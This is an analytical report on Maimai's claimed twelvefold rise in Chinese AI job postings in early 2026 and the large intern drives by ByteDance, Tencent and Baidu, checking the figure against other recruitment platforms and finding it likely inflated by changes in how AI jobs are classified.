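# The twelvefold rise in Chinese AI job postings and the intern drives of early 2026

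## What was reported in March 2026?

In early March 2026, several of China's largest internet companies began recruiting university students as interns by the thousand, with AI jobs prominent among the openings. At the same time, Maimai, a Chinese career platform, reported that AI job postings in January and February had risen about twelvefold from a year earlier. The two developments concern different people, though news outlets soon reported them as one story about a contest for AI talent. Maimai counted job advertisements aimed mainly at people who already work, while the companies were looking for students who would not graduate until late 2026 or 2027.

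Maimai combines job listings with social networking, and most of its users are experienced professionals. Its AI postings are newly published job advertisements that it classes as AI positions; other platforms use their own rules. Maimai compares these postings with all new postings in the "new economy", which China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026) describes as industries driven by technologies such as the internet, big data, cloud computing and AI.

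The story mainly involves three companies. ByteDance owns the video app TikTok and runs Doubao, a chatbot whose success had put the company ahead in China's consumer AI market by 2025, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance launches largest-ever intern recruitment as AI fuels growth* (2026). Tencent, based in Shenzhen, runs the messaging app WeChat and also lists payments, cloud computing, digital content and AI among its businesses. Baidu, founded in Beijing in 2000, is best known for its search engine. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Baidu*, describes it as one of the few firms that make everything from AI chips to applications.

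### The sequence of announcements

ByteDance launched its ByteIntern programme on Friday 6 March. It planned to take more than 7,000 interns from universities around the world and described the drive as the largest in its history. Tencent announced more than 10,000 internships in the first days of March, Liu reported in *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Vie for AI Interns* for the financial news outlet Yicai.

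Maimai's data for January and February were circulating by Monday 9 March. That day, GMT8 Press' *The pressure of spring recruitment competition has eased somewhat* (2026) reported that new-economy postings were up 12.77% on a year earlier and that the number of candidates per posting had fallen from 2.24 to 1.79. The 12.77% figure covers all new postings in the new economy, whereas the twelvefold rise covers only AI postings.

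On Tuesday 10 March, Baidu opened more than 5,000 summer internships, its largest intern intake so far, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, started its spring campus recruitment the same day. Also that day, People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, reported the twelvefold rise in AI job postings, and *Demand for AI talent in China outpaces job postings* (He Huifeng, 2026) relayed the figure in English in the South China Morning Post.

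CnTechPost's *China tech giants spark fierce AI talent war with massive hiring drives* (2026), published that same day, reports the intern programmes of ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu a few lines before Maimai's count of AI postings. Liu's article of 11 March and China Daily's of 19 March also report both.

Some details changed as the story was repeated. CnTechPost first reported that ByteDance had more than 4,800 places in research and development (R&D), without saying that all of them were in AI. Liu described them as places in "AI research and development", and China Daily wrote of R&D roles "centered around AI". ByteDance was certainly looking for AI talent, but the notice in UC San Diego's *ByteIntern Program* (2026) lists eight areas of work, including sales, marketing and game design.

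### How hiring works in China

Chinese employers recruit experienced workers and students through separate channels. Experienced hiring (in Chinese, literally "social recruitment") goes on all year. A company advertises when it needs a particular person or skill, and it usually wants somebody soon. According to the University of Edinburgh's careers advice in *Finding work in China*, many private firms, especially smaller ones, have no yearly recruitment plan and prefer people who can start straight away.

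Hiring nonetheless has a busy season after the Spring Festival, the Lunar New Year holiday in January or February. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai leads nation in post-Spring Festival job openings* (2026) summarises an analysis by the recruitment company 51job of the weeks after the 2026 holiday. It describes the first recruitment session of spring as a long-established peak, when employers typically fill their key positions for the year ahead.

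Campus recruitment covers students and new graduates and follows the academic year, with the main round in autumn. According to the University of Manchester's *留学生中国就业 Working in China*, employers advertise and fill most graduate jobs between September and December, and technology companies often begin in August or earlier. The spring round, in March and April, is smaller and often fills jobs left open in autumn. Guides give slightly different dates, partly because some count the whole process. The Shanghai government's *Autumn recruitment guide* (2026), for instance, extends the autumn season to February. On its timetable, students apply from September to November, take tests and interviews in November and December, and receive offers between December and February.

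A student who doesn't find a job in the autumn hiring season can wait months for one. Caixin's *AI Hiring Thaw Helps Relieve Tech Talent Glut in China* (2025) describes Li Haoran, who had not studied computer science and did not get a satisfactory offer in the autumn of 2024. Li kept interning and interviewing until May, then found a job in the large-model division of a major technology company.

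Companies recruit interns before they recruit graduates. ByteIntern was primarily for the class of 2027, which ByteDance defines as students graduating between September 2026 and August 2027. Tencent's notice to students gave a slightly wider window, from September 2026 to December 2027. A student finishing a degree in June 2027 could apply to ByteIntern in March 2026, fifteen months before graduating, and work at the company that summer. ByteDance opened its main campus recruitment for the same class five months later, on 3 August (Yicai, 2026). Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026), published on 6 August, reported that Alibaba, JD.com and Baidu were also recruiting 2027 graduates. A student hired through ByteDance's main round would normally start work in the summer of 2027 or by that September.

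Companies start so early because they can offer permanent jobs to students on conversion internships, which give them some months to see the students at work before rivals make their autumn offers. ByteDance made all of its internships convertible and expected to convert more than half of them. A representative of Baidu promised outstanding interns the chance of a formal offer. In 2025, Tencent's global head of recruitment, Luo Haibo, had told Newsgd that the company put a strong focus on turning successful interns into full-time staff. One of the recruits in that report, the computer science student Qiao Zijiang, had joined Tencent's campus ambassador programme in his second year at university, which helped him get an internship later.

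Large intern drives are normal at this time of year, so the March timing was not itself a sign of unusual urgency. Alibaba opened its internships for the class of 2026 on 27 February 2025, according to 勃潺 (2025) in *阿里巴巴2026届春招启动 AI相关岗位占比近五成*. Baidu followed in March of that year and Tencent announced its intern plan in April, according to 罗 (2025) in *大厂各显神通 AI人才争夺战打响*. If the 2026 drives were exceptional, it has to be because of their size or the share of AI work in them.

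### Postings, vacancies, offers and hires

Reports about recruitment use terms that sound interchangeable but mean different things, such as "posting" (an advertisement) and "vacancy" (a job that an employer wants to fill). One posting can cover ten identical vacancies, and a company can advertise a single vacancy on several platforms or post it again after a failed search. Some recruitment is also for future needs. 51job's account of the post-holiday season mentions "talent reserves" for key positions, and an advertisement meant to build a reserve may not correspond to a current vacancy.

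A company makes an offer to a particular person, who becomes a hire only after accepting it and starting work.

Maimai's twelvefold figure counts postings, so it is good evidence that companies advertised many more jobs that Maimai classes as AI positions, but it does not show how many people were hired. Recruitment platforms are not well placed to find out, since much of what follows an application takes place between the employer and the candidate. Researchers who work directly with platform data face the same limit. A team from Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin examined more than 1.62 million pairings of jobs and job seekers from 2021 to 2025 to see how well people's education fitted the jobs they sought. In *人工智能大语言模型技术影响下的劳动力市场求职错配情况报告*, 张, 于 and colleagues (2025) could refer only to applications that were relatively likely to end in a hire.

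The intern drives raise a similar problem because news reports used different terms for the same figures. Baidu's figure of 5,000 appears as "positions" in the Internet Info Agency's report, as "posts" in Liu's and as "offers" in CnTechPost's. If Baidu had 5,000 positions to fill, it would probably have to make more than 5,000 offers, since some students would decline. Tencent's notice advertised more than 10,000 internship positions, and CnTechPost reported this as a plan to hire more than 10,000 interns. The companies announced these numbers at the start of their drives, before most applicants could have had an answer. Any permanent job offers to the interns, and any resulting hires, would come months later.

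The twelvefold rise is "year on year", which means Maimai compared January and February 2026 with the same months of 2025. It is not a jump from December to January. Analysts prefer annual comparisons when activity is seasonal, as Chinese hiring is.

The Spring Festival complicates the comparison because its date moves. In 2025 it fell on 29 January and the public holiday ended on 4 February, which left more than three weeks of the post-holiday rush inside Maimai's two months. In 2026 it fell on 17 February. *China's AI-Skilled Job Postings Triple in Week After Lunar New Year Break* (Lin, 2026) gives the first week after the holiday as 24 February to 1 March, so only five days of the rush came before the end of February. The later date is not a plausible explanation for a twelvefold rise. Its effect on Maimai's count is hard to estimate, since it also left more ordinary working weeks before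 the festival, but if the rush matters as much as 51job suggests, it probably held the 2026 figure down.

### Two markets in one story

Maimai's report is about experienced hiring. Its title, as translated in GMT8 Press' *Internet big companies start spring recruitment* (2026), begins "Social Job Seeking" and includes "Middle and High-End Talents". "Social" is a literal translation of the Chinese term for experienced hiring. More than 70% of new-economy positions in Maimai's data required at least three years of work experience, while positions for new graduates or people with less than a year of experience had fallen by about 20%.

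Maimai's count ended with February, and the intern drives at ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu began in March. The drives would have come too late to contribute to the twelvefold rise even if Maimai had included student internships.

The two groups differ widely in pay. Liu's article reports that R&D and product interns at ByteDance could earn up to 500 yuan a day, which comes to about 11,000 yuan (roughly $1,600) for a month of 22 working days. A few paragraphs later, it gives a monthly salary of 60,738 yuan for AI roles, from Maimai's data. That is more than five times as much, and a reader could easily mistake it for what a successful student might expect to earn.

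Maimai's figures and the intern drives may have been reported together partly because the Chinese press uses "spring recruitment" for both the campus round and the general hiring season after the holiday. Ant Group's campaign was part of the campus round, while Maimai's report, which emphasized people several years into a career, was about the general season. Liu wrote that AI had become the "main battlefield" of this year's spring recruitment and cited Maimai's figures as support, in an article otherwise about interns.

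The combination appeared again in May, when Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026) opened its analysis of graduates' prospects with Maimai's finding that AI roles made up 26.2% of new-economy openings in January and February, up from 2.3% a year earlier.

The two markets are connected. The same companies recruit in both, and a firm that is short of experienced AI engineers has a good reason to train students who can fill such jobs in 2027. The intern drives are thus reasonable evidence that large companies expected their need for AI staff to continue. They don't show that openings for students had multiplied at anything like the rate of Maimai's AI postings. *AI-related hiring rises as roles expand* (Li, 2026) cited Maimai's separate figures for campus recruitment, in which openings of all kinds grew by only 3.56% in the first five months of the year, although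 demand for AI talent within that market was still accelerating.

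## What exactly rose twelvefold?

Maimai's figure covers new-economy advertisements on one website, which is only part of the Chinese labour market. It also depends heavily on which advertisements Maimai calls AI positions.

### What Maimai counted

China Daily gives the fullest English account of Maimai's report. It puts the AI share of new-economy postings at 26.23%, up from 2.29%, and the average salary for AI positions at about 26% above the new-economy average. At the end of February, Maimai found only one qualified candidate for every seven openings for high-performance computing engineers, who build and run the large computer systems that AI models need.

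China Daily, Liu and GMT8 Press all give percentages but not the numbers of postings used to calculate them. Jiemian's *China's AI hiring boom sees surge in non-technical roles* gives a rough idea of scale, reporting that by July 2025 more than 1,000 companies had posted 72,000 AI-related openings on the platform.

According to He, the "new economy" includes healthcare, renewable energy and semiconductors as well as internet, cloud computing and AI companies. AI therefore appears in the statistics both as an industry and as a type of job that any of these industries might advertise. A solar-panel manufacturer that advertises for a machine-learning engineer could add to the AI count without being an AI company.

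Journalists dropped some of these limits when they repeated the figure. He's article described growth in AI postings "in China". Liu wrote that AI roles accounted for 26% of "all job openings", which would include jobs in restaurants, schools and building sites. Caixin kept the restriction and wrote of openings at new-economy companies.

None of these accounts explains how Maimai decides that a posting is an AI position, and Maimai does not appear to have published a rule. It could go by the job title, a category the employer selects, words in the description, or the employer's line of business. The choice matters because a search of job titles would miss an advertisement for a "backend engineer" that mentions large models only in the description.

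Maimai's other reports suggest that it counts a broad range of jobs as AI jobs. TechNode (2025) reported that AI companies recruiting on the platform in July 2025 were also hiring for design, sales, finance and administration. In September 2026, Maimai sorted AI positions into three groups, and *脉脉报告揭AI人才争夺战* (赵雯琪, 2026) gives each group's share of AI postings for January to July. Jobs developing AI applications made up 60.97%, jobs on the underlying technology 24.55%, and what Maimai calls "business effectiveness" jobs, where people bring AI into a company's ordinary work, 14.48%. Maimai published these categories six months after the twelvefold figure, so it may have defined AI jobs differently in March.

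### A thousand postings

This table converts Maimai's percentages into numbers of advertisements, which are easier to follow, starting from an imagined 1,000 new-economy postings in January and February 2025. These counts and the other calculations in this section are the author's own.

| New-economy postings | Jan–Feb 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,128 | +12.8% |
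| AI positions | 23 | 296 | 12.9 times as many |
| All other positions | 977 | 832 | −15% |
| Postings that ask for AI skills | 224 | 388 | +74% |

Of the original 1,000 postings, 2.29%, or about 23, were for AI positions. Total postings grew by 12.77% to about 1,128, and 26.23% of those, or about 296, were for AI positions. AI postings in early 2026 were therefore 12.9 times their old level, an increase of 11.9 times the original number.

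The growth rate of 12.77% comes from GMT8 Press' *Pulse* (2026), which credits it to a Maimai publication with a different title from the one that contained the AI figures. Combining the growth rate with those figures assumes that both describe the same pool of postings, and the result suggests that they do. If total postings had not grown, the change in AI's share would mean that AI postings rose only 10.5-fold. With 12.77% growth, the rise is 11.9-fold, which Maimai could fairly round to "about 12".

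The multiple is so large partly because the starting number is so small. If Maimai had counted ten more of the 1,000 postings in early 2025 as AI positions, the base would have been 33 and the growth about ninefold. A slightly different rule, or a few dozen misclassified advertisements per thousand, could greatly change the headline multiple, while the same error in the 2026 count would barely affect it.

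There is little sign that the small base was the result of a bad year. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Tech Firms Want LLM Experts. AI Majors Need Not Apply* (2025) reported data from Liepin, another recruitment platform, for the same two months of 2025, when postings for AI-related technical positions had already risen by more than a fifth.

The table also has a less encouraging line, which the news reports left out. For every 1,000 postings in the base period, AI postings rose by 273, while the total rose by only 128. If Maimai's figures are taken literally, all other postings must therefore have fallen by 145, or about 15%, during a period the platform presented as a recovery.

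### From "12 times" to "twelvefold"

The usual Chinese phrase for this sort of growth is 增长12倍, literally "grow 12 times". Read strictly, the number is the amount added, so 增长1倍 means doubling and 增长12倍 means growing to 13 times the original size. In English, a twelvefold increase normally means growing to 12 times the original size.

GMT8 Press followed the Chinese wording closely on 13 March, describing AI positions as "increasing by approximately 12 times". China Daily put the increase at "about twelvefold", and He at "about 12-fold". Liu wrote that the number of AI roles was "surging about 12 times", which an English reader could take to mean a rise either to 12 times the earlier number or by 12 times that number.

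Chinese writers don't always use 倍 strictly for the size of an increase, but Maimai's later figures show that Maimai does. For January to April, a commentator writing as 登顶可选 (2026), in *AI招聘企业数增长24.8%*, gives the growth in AI postings as 8.7倍 and the change in their share as 2.78% to 22.03%. GMT8 Press' *Maimai* (2026) adds that all new-economy postings grew by 22.6%. The change in share and the overall growth together put AI postings at 9.7 times their old level, so the 8.7 must be the increase. Maimai's figures for January to July are reported the same way, with 观点新媒体 (2026), in *脉脉人才智库发布AI人才流动报告*, giving growth of nearly 8倍 where 赵雯琪 has 789.47%.

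"Nearly thirteenfold" would therefore have been the better translation, since the usual English version slightly understates the growth in Maimai's count. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about what counts as an AI position.

### Jobs that ask for AI skills

Maimai's report contains another measure of demand for AI, which received much less attention. According to China Daily, 34.39% of newly posted positions explicitly required skills related to AI or large models, up from 22.35% a year earlier. If these percentages refer to the same new-economy postings, the number asking for AI skills grew by about 74%. That is a large rise for a year in which postings overall grew by less than 13%, but it is far less than twelvefold.

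The two measures were also much further apart in 2025 than in 2026. In early 2025, postings that asked for AI skills outnumbered those Maimai classed as AI positions by almost ten to one, so most jobs that required AI skills fell outside its AI class. A year later, the ratio was only 1.3 to one.

Some jobs ask for AI skills but are not AI positions, such as a marketing job that requires familiarity with AI writing tools. If every AI position also asks for AI skills, there were about 201 of these postings in early 2025 and only 92 in early 2026. The number would have fallen by more than half in a year when, as GMT8 Press reported from Maimai's own data, companies had begun to treat AI ability as mandatory. One would expect it to rise as more postings for accountants, designers and salespeople asked for AI skills.

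The assumption behind that calculation may be wrong, because Maimai's AI class might include jobs that need no AI skills, such as a finance manager at an AI company. If such postings multiplied, the in-between group might have shrunk less than the calculation implies. Even so, AI positions grew by 109 more postings than positions asking for AI skills did. Either many advertisements that already asked for AI skills moved into the AI class, or the class took in many more jobs that did not ask for them. Neither is what people usually mean by a twelvefold rise in demand for AI talent.

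### New jobs, new titles or a new rule?

The count could have risen because companies created new jobs or because they gave AI titles to jobs they would have advertised anyway. Maimai may also have changed how it classifies advertisements, so that similar postings counted as AI positions in 2026 but not in 2025. All three could have happened at once, and the percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

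There is good evidence that some of the jobs were new. iTiger's *Major Tech Giants Launch Recruitment Drives Targeting Tens of Thousands* reports that Alibaba added seven types of position when it opened its recruitment in March 2026. One was for engineers who optimise AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Few companies would have needed such a specialist a couple of years earlier. China Daily linked part of the demand to the popularity of the open-source agent OpenClaw. The shortage of high-performance computing engineers, with seven vacancies per candidate, also suggests that some jobs were new, because renaming existing jobs could not create such a shortage unless the new titles required skills that few people have.

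The rise in requirements for AI skills also supports this explanation. If postings with such requirements had grown only as fast as the market, their number would have risen from 224 to about 252. It rose to about 388, some 136 more than general growth can account for. Some employers may have added the requirement because it was fashionable, but it's unlikely that all of them did.

It is harder to tell how many of the jobs were old ones with new titles. Among technical AI jobs, the fastest growth in January to July 2026 was in forward-deployed engineers, who work at a customer's premises to get a system running. Postings for them rose by 1,522.73%, according to 赵雯琪. But software companies have long sent engineers to customers, and Maimai's category also includes the more traditional-sounding "field deployment engineer". A company that used to advertise for somebody to install its software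 may now want the same person to install its AI agents, which changes the work, perhaps a lot, but does not necessarily add a job.

登顶可选 reports that many advertisements for jobs with "product", "application" or "solutions" in the title now require experience with large models and agent projects. Ideally, candidates should also have a degree from a leading university and a background in a big technology company and the relevant industry. Maimai's founder, Lin Fan, predicted in September that technology companies would hire "basically only" AI talent the following year, explaining that employers would increasingly look for AI ability in every position. If any position that calls for AI ability counts as an AI position, the category could eventually cover most of the new economy even if employers added no jobs. Maimai has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for recruiting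 AI talent.

Retitling would explain the apparent 15% fall in other positions. Caixin's *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026) reported that active postings for software engineers on the platform Boss Zhipin rose by 10.9% in the first four months of 2026. If employers were still looking for more programmers, Maimai's non-AI jobs may have shrunk partly because programming jobs were given AI titles. The comparison is only suggestive because Boss Zhipin has different users, counts active rather than new postings, and may include AI engineers among its software engineers.

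How much of the rise retitling could explain depends on how many non-AI jobs companies would otherwise have advertised, which nobody observed. If demand for non-AI work was flat and all 145 missing postings were given AI titles, AI postings would have gone from 23 to about 151 without them, still more than a sixfold rise. If demand for non-AI work had instead grown by 12.77%, like the whole market, retitling could account for about 270 postings. Without those, AI postings would have grown no faster than the rest.

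Most of the growth in AI postings must have come from technical jobs, where roles such as software engineer and AI application engineer are hardest to tell apart. According to 赵雯琪, the fastest-growing non-technical AI job in January to July was product manager. Postings for it slightly more than doubled (up 120.54%), while AI postings as a whole rose to almost nine times their old level. Employers who retitled jobs were therefore probably not mainly putting "AI" in front of sales or administrative ones.

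A change in Maimai's classification is the least visible of the three explanations, since no account of the report mentions one. But Maimai's own figures are hard to reconcile with each other, and employers' behaviour does not easily explain why.

The clearest example is campus recruitment. 徐晓风 (2026), in *脉脉发布最新校招数据*, gives the AI share of Maimai's campus postings in January to May as 26.41% in 2025 and 37.56% in 2026. Among new-economy postings in general, Maimai's figures for January to April were 2.78% and 22.03%. The AI share was therefore more than nine times as high in campus postings as in postings overall in 2025, but less than twice as high in 2026. Campus recruitment may well lean towards technical jobs at large companies, but it would have done so in both years. More likely, Maimai used a broader rule for the campus figures in both years, since it is hard to believe that employers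 in early 2025 wanted AI skills from a quarter of their graduates but had almost no AI jobs for experienced people.

The AI share also changed oddly during 2026. It was 26.23% for January and February, 22.03% for January to April and 32.62% for January to July. If the number of postings was the same every month, the share must have dropped to about 18% in March and April, then jumped to about 47% from May to July. Hiring can be uneven, and more postings in the busy spring months would make the dip smaller, but a jump that large still looks more like a change in how postings were counted. By the start of July, Maimai had introduced new AI tags on its recruitment service, although 徐晓风 describes them as labels for candidates rather than for advertisements.

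The figures for 2025 conflict in a similar way. Jiemian reported that AI postings in January to July were up more than tenfold, whereas *Demand for AI talent drives new employment opportunities, sectors* (Li, 2025) gave growth of 543% for January to October. Suppose there had been one AI posting a month in 2024. Tenfold growth would mean more than 70 postings by the end of July 2025, but growth of 543% would mean only 64 by the end of October, and the total cannot fall as months are added. Unless AI postings in 2024 were heavily concentrated in late summer and autumn, Maimai cannot have used the same count for both figures.

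These discrepancies show that Maimai changed which jobs it counted as AI jobs from one report to the next, although they do not prove that it applied different rules to the two halves of its January–February comparison. Only 23 in 1,000 postings counted as AI jobs in the base period, so the twelvefold figure is unusually sensitive to any such change. Reclassification by Maimai, or employers' use of new job titles, probably accounts for a large part of the increase. The 74% growth in postings that ask for AI skills is a more cautious measure of how much demand rose, because it depends less on job titles. To settle the question, Maimai would have to classify its postings from early 2025 and early 2026 by a single published rule.

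## Do other measures show the same jump?

No other recruitment platform reported anything close to a twelvefold rise in AI jobs. Apart from one count of a narrow speciality, the largest increase elsewhere was about threefold, and most were below 75%. Maimai's own count of AI postings for students and new graduates rose by less than 50%.

The main alternative measures come from three other Chinese recruitment platforms and the accounting firm PwC. Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) gives the growth in newly posted AI jobs on Boss Zhipin. Liepin's figure, which Lin reported, covers jobs that require proficiency with AI tools. Zhaopin publishes several counts, including one of jobs related to AI agents (Shanghai government, *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay*, 2026) and one of all jobs in the AI industry (张 and 应, *二季度招聘企业数同比增加8.5%*,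 2026). PwC's *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026) uses data from the labour-market analytics company Lightcast to track postings from 2018 to 2025 that require AI skills.

The table shows these alongside Maimai's later figures, including the January to April figures from Li (2026), *Smart tech reshaping hiring trends, workplace dynamics*.

| Data from | Reported by | Period | What it counts | Growth on a year earlier |
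|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maimai | Li | Jan–Apr 2026 | New-economy AI positions | 870% (8.7-fold) |
| Maimai | 赵雯琪 | Jan–Jul 2026 | New-economy AI positions | 789% |
| Maimai | Li | Jan–May 2026 | AI postings in campus recruitment | 47.3% |
| Boss Zhipin | Caixin | 2025 | New AI postings, monthly average | 74.1% |
| Liepin | Lin | 24 Feb–1 Mar 2026 | Jobs requiring AI tools | 215% |
| Zhaopin | Shanghai government | Three weeks after the 2026 Spring Festival | AI-agent jobs | 455% |
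| Zhaopin | 张 and 应 | Apr–Jun 2026 | All jobs in the AI industry | 12.4% |
| Lightcast | PwC | 2025 | Postings requiring AI skills | 32% |

PwC gives the number of postings for each year, from which the 32% follows. The other calculations below are also the author's own.

### What the other platforms count

The 12.4% figure comes from a quarterly report in which Zhaopin compares hiring across industries. AI was well behind robotics, where postings grew by 38.4%, and pet services, the fastest-growing industry at 43.2%.

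A count of postings by industry includes every job that AI companies advertise, whether or not it involves AI. 凤凰网科技's *智联：上半年AI行业招聘企业数同比增24.8% 职位数同比增10.6%* (2026) breaks down the AI industry's postings for the first half of the year. Mechanical engineers made up 6.8% of them, software developers 6.2% and AI engineers 6.1%. The count also misses many AI specialists, presumably including AI engineers at internet companies, because Zhaopin treats software and the internet as industries separate from AI. In Zhaopin's count by occupation, postings for AI engineers were up 21.8% in the second quarter.

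Zhaopin's figures also allow a rough comparison with Maimai's for the months of the twelvefold rise. AI-industry postings grew by 10.6% in the first half of 2026 and by 12.4% in the second quarter, so they must have grown by about 9% in the first quarter, unless the two quarters of 2025 were very different in size. The number of companies hiring rose much faster, by 24.8%, so each company advertised on average about 11% fewer jobs than a year earlier.

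Growth in AI-related hiring has been uneven. Zhaopin put it at 11% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025). Caixin's *China's Labor Market Pivots Toward AI and Service Sectors* (2026) gives fourth-quarter growth of 43.1% for the industry and 110.1% for algorithm engineers. The newest figure, for the third quarter of 2026, is 5.2%. 每经网's *AI人才缺口大 AI工程师月起薪可达1.8万元* (2026) cites state television for this figure and doesn't name the recruitment platform, though the industry categories resemble Zhaopin's.

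The 455% rise in AI-agent jobs is the closest figure to Maimai's from another platform, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Zhaopin linked the rise to the release of OpenClaw in February 2026. Few employers would have mentioned agents in an advertisement a year earlier, so the starting number was probably small. Many of the postings were for familiar jobs, with algorithm engineers accounting for 25.9% and Java and Python programmers for another 12.8%. The surge also seems to have been strongest in those first weeks, since Zhaopin's growth figure for agent developers over the half-year was 244%.

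Over the same three weeks, Zhaopin's postings for AI engineers that were open to new graduates grew by 39.2%. That was 17 percentage points faster than postings overall, but far below 455%, so it would be a mistake to quote the 455% figure for AI jobs in general.

Liepin's 215% is a broader measure because it includes product, operations and creative jobs in which people use AI tools but do not build them. Lin attributed part of the rise to several AI applications launched around the holiday. Employers may have quickly added the newest tools to their requirements, but the figure covers a single week, so it can't show whether they kept doing so.

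Boss Zhipin's figures cover whole years, which makes them less sensitive to holidays and product launches. Average monthly AI postings grew by 8.5% in 2023, 36.5% in 2024 and 74.1% in 2025. Growth accelerated, but postings rose only about 2.6-fold over the three years. Maimai reported a larger increase for every period of 2025 it published.

PwC's series goes back furthest and gives the least support to the idea of a boom. Employers posted about 768,000 jobs requiring AI skills in 2021 and 766,000 in 2022. The number fell to 368,000 in 2023, when, according to PwC, the industries that hired most AI workers shifted from expanding to cutting costs. It rose to 374,000 in 2024 and 494,000 in 2025, which was still 36% below 2021 and below the 619,000 posted in 2018.

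PwC nonetheless found that the AI share of postings kept rising, reaching 6.4% in 2025. That share can rise even as the number of AI postings falls, if total postings fall faster. Reports that give only Maimai's share can therefore make demand look stronger than a long series of posting counts would.

About three-quarters of the increase in AI postings that PwC found in 2025 came from what it calls AI user jobs, which need AI literacy or the ability to apply AI. Postings for these jobs rose by 50.8%, while those for AI developers rose by 15.5%. The data are better for formal sectors such as finance and technology than for China's large informal labour market, and they end before Maimai's twelvefold period begins. Still, if AI postings in PwC's data had grown by Maimai's multiple, there would be more than six million a year, compared with about 7.7 million postings of all kinds in the dataset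 in 2025.

### Testing Maimai's figures for 2025

Maimai's later reports for 2026 aren't independent evidence of the twelvefold rise, because their comparisons all start from the same very low count in early 2025. AI postings were still at nearly nine times their earlier level for January to July, when 观点新媒体 put their share at 32.62%.

One company's figure suggests that part of the growth was real. AI postings by DeepSeek, which develops large language models, rose by 601.40% in January to July, according to 赵雯琪. Most jobs at such a company would count as AI jobs under any sensible rule, so it had few other jobs to retitle as AI jobs. But DeepSeek is also young and was expanding quickly, so its growth is weak evidence about employers in general.

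The figures for 2025 are a better test because Maimai published them at different times for overlapping periods. In August it reported a more than tenfold rise for January to July, which Jiemian relayed. That conflicts with the 543% rise it reported in December for January to October. The December report also put growth for September alone at more than elevenfold, which makes the conflict worse.

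Growth over ten months is the average of each month's growth, weighted by that month's postings in 2024. In the earlier example, with one AI posting a month in 2024, January to July 2025 already had at least 70 postings, but the total for all ten months was 64. September adds at least 11, so August and October together would need to have had minus 17 postings to give that total.

AI postings were not spread evenly across 2024, and a busy autumn that year would lower the ten-month figure. But to reconcile the three figures, August, September and October 2024 would each have to have had more than five times as many AI postings as an average month earlier that year, and September 2025 about six times as many as the months on either side of it. This assumes that August and October 2025 were each no busier than an average month from January to July 2025.

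The reports show no sign of a sudden slump in AI postings in August. TechNode reported from the August data that AI postings in July 2025 had risen to about 29 times their January 2024 level, which suggests a steep climb and makes such a slump unlikely.

The two figures from December can come from a single count. If September grew elevenfold, the other nine months need only have grown about sixfold to give 543% overall. The January–July figure that Maimai published in August does not fit, because it is about twice what the December count implies. Under that count, growth in those seven months was probably between 4.5-fold and sixfold, if August and October grew at least as fast as the earlier months but no faster than September.

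The same two reports conflict on non-technical AI jobs. According to Jiemian, these jobs rose 7.7 times in the August data, more slowly than AI jobs as a whole, so their share of AI postings must have fallen. But according to Caixin, the December report showed their share rising from 12% in 2024 to about 17%. Maimai evidently counted different sets of jobs in the two reports.

Its rule seems to have changed again before March 2026. Li reported Maimai's ranking of companies by the AI share of their new postings from January to October 2025. The carmaker Xpeng came first with 19.32%, followed by Ant Group with 17.87% and Huawei with 16.62%. In January and February 2026, the average for the whole new economy was 26.23%, higher than Xpeng's share a few months earlier. The ranking may have excluded small AI companies, whose shares would surely be higher, but there can't have been enough of them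 to raise the average so far above the shares of Ant Group and Huawei.

Even the share of postings that ask for AI skills has this problem, though less severely. Maimai's March report put the share at 22.35% for January and February 2025, while its December report gave 19.18% for January to October. If both reports used the same keywords, the share must have fallen to an average of about 18% from March to October 2025, then climbed to 34.39% in early 2026. Maimai more likely used a longer keyword list for the March report. The 74% growth calculated earlier is still usable if Maimai applied that longer list to both years, since both of its percentages come from the March report.

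The share of postings mentioning AI in the December report, 19.18%, was about 7 percentage points higher than a year earlier, an increase of nearly 60%. Total postings changed little in 2025, so the number mentioning AI must also have risen by roughly 60%. That is between PwC's 32% and Boss Zhipin's 74.1% for the same year. AI hiring on Maimai therefore doesn't seem to have grown ten times faster than elsewhere, and the outlier is Maimai's count of AI positions.

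### Working back to 2024

If Maimai used the same definition for its 2025 and 2026 growth figures, chaining them together should give a believable number of AI jobs for 2024. January to July is the best period for this because Maimai published growth for it in both years.

This example starts with 1,000 new-economy postings in those months of 2024. The total for 2025 was probably about the same or slightly lower, since Jiemian News' *Companies with over 10,000 employees lead job posting growth in 2025* reports that only companies of that size posted more jobs that year, and only 2.33% more. For 2026, the example uses growth of 20%, a little below the 22.6% that Maimai gave for January to April.

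There would then be 1,200 postings in 2026, of which 32.62%, or about 391, were for AI positions. AI postings had increased by 789%, so there were about 44 in 2025. That number was itself at least a tenfold increase, so there were only about four in 2024. Using the lower figure of 543% for growth in 2025 raises the 2024 number to seven.

A share below 1% is implausibly low for AI jobs among new postings in China's technology industries in 2024. In Maimai's own keyword count, about 12% of postings mentioned AI or large models that year. PwC's totals imply that about 5% of postings in its broader data required AI skills. Algorithm engineering, the most in-demand technical job in Maimai's 2025 ranking, was also not a new profession.

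A figure of four in 1,000 might make sense if Maimai at first counted only a few recent job titles, such as those that include "large model", but not if it counted the same range of jobs that made up a third of the new economy's postings in 2026. The increase must therefore reflect a broader category as well as more jobs.

The chain looks no more plausible when checked against figures from early 2025. Deep News' *ByteDance and Alibaba Lead Fierce AI Talent War as Related Positions Surge* reports a tenfold rise on Maimai in February 2025. The Liepin data mentioned earlier show postings for technical AI jobs up by just over a fifth in January and February 2025. Differences between the two platforms' users could explain some of that gap, but not most of it.

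### Who the platforms serve

Pay is the clearest sign that the platforms serve different people. AI positions on Maimai paid an average of 60,738 yuan a month in January and February 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Artificial Intelligence Job Boom with Rising Salaries and Strict Experience Requirements* (2026) reports a median of 25,340 yuan for AI-related jobs on 51job, less than half the Maimai average.

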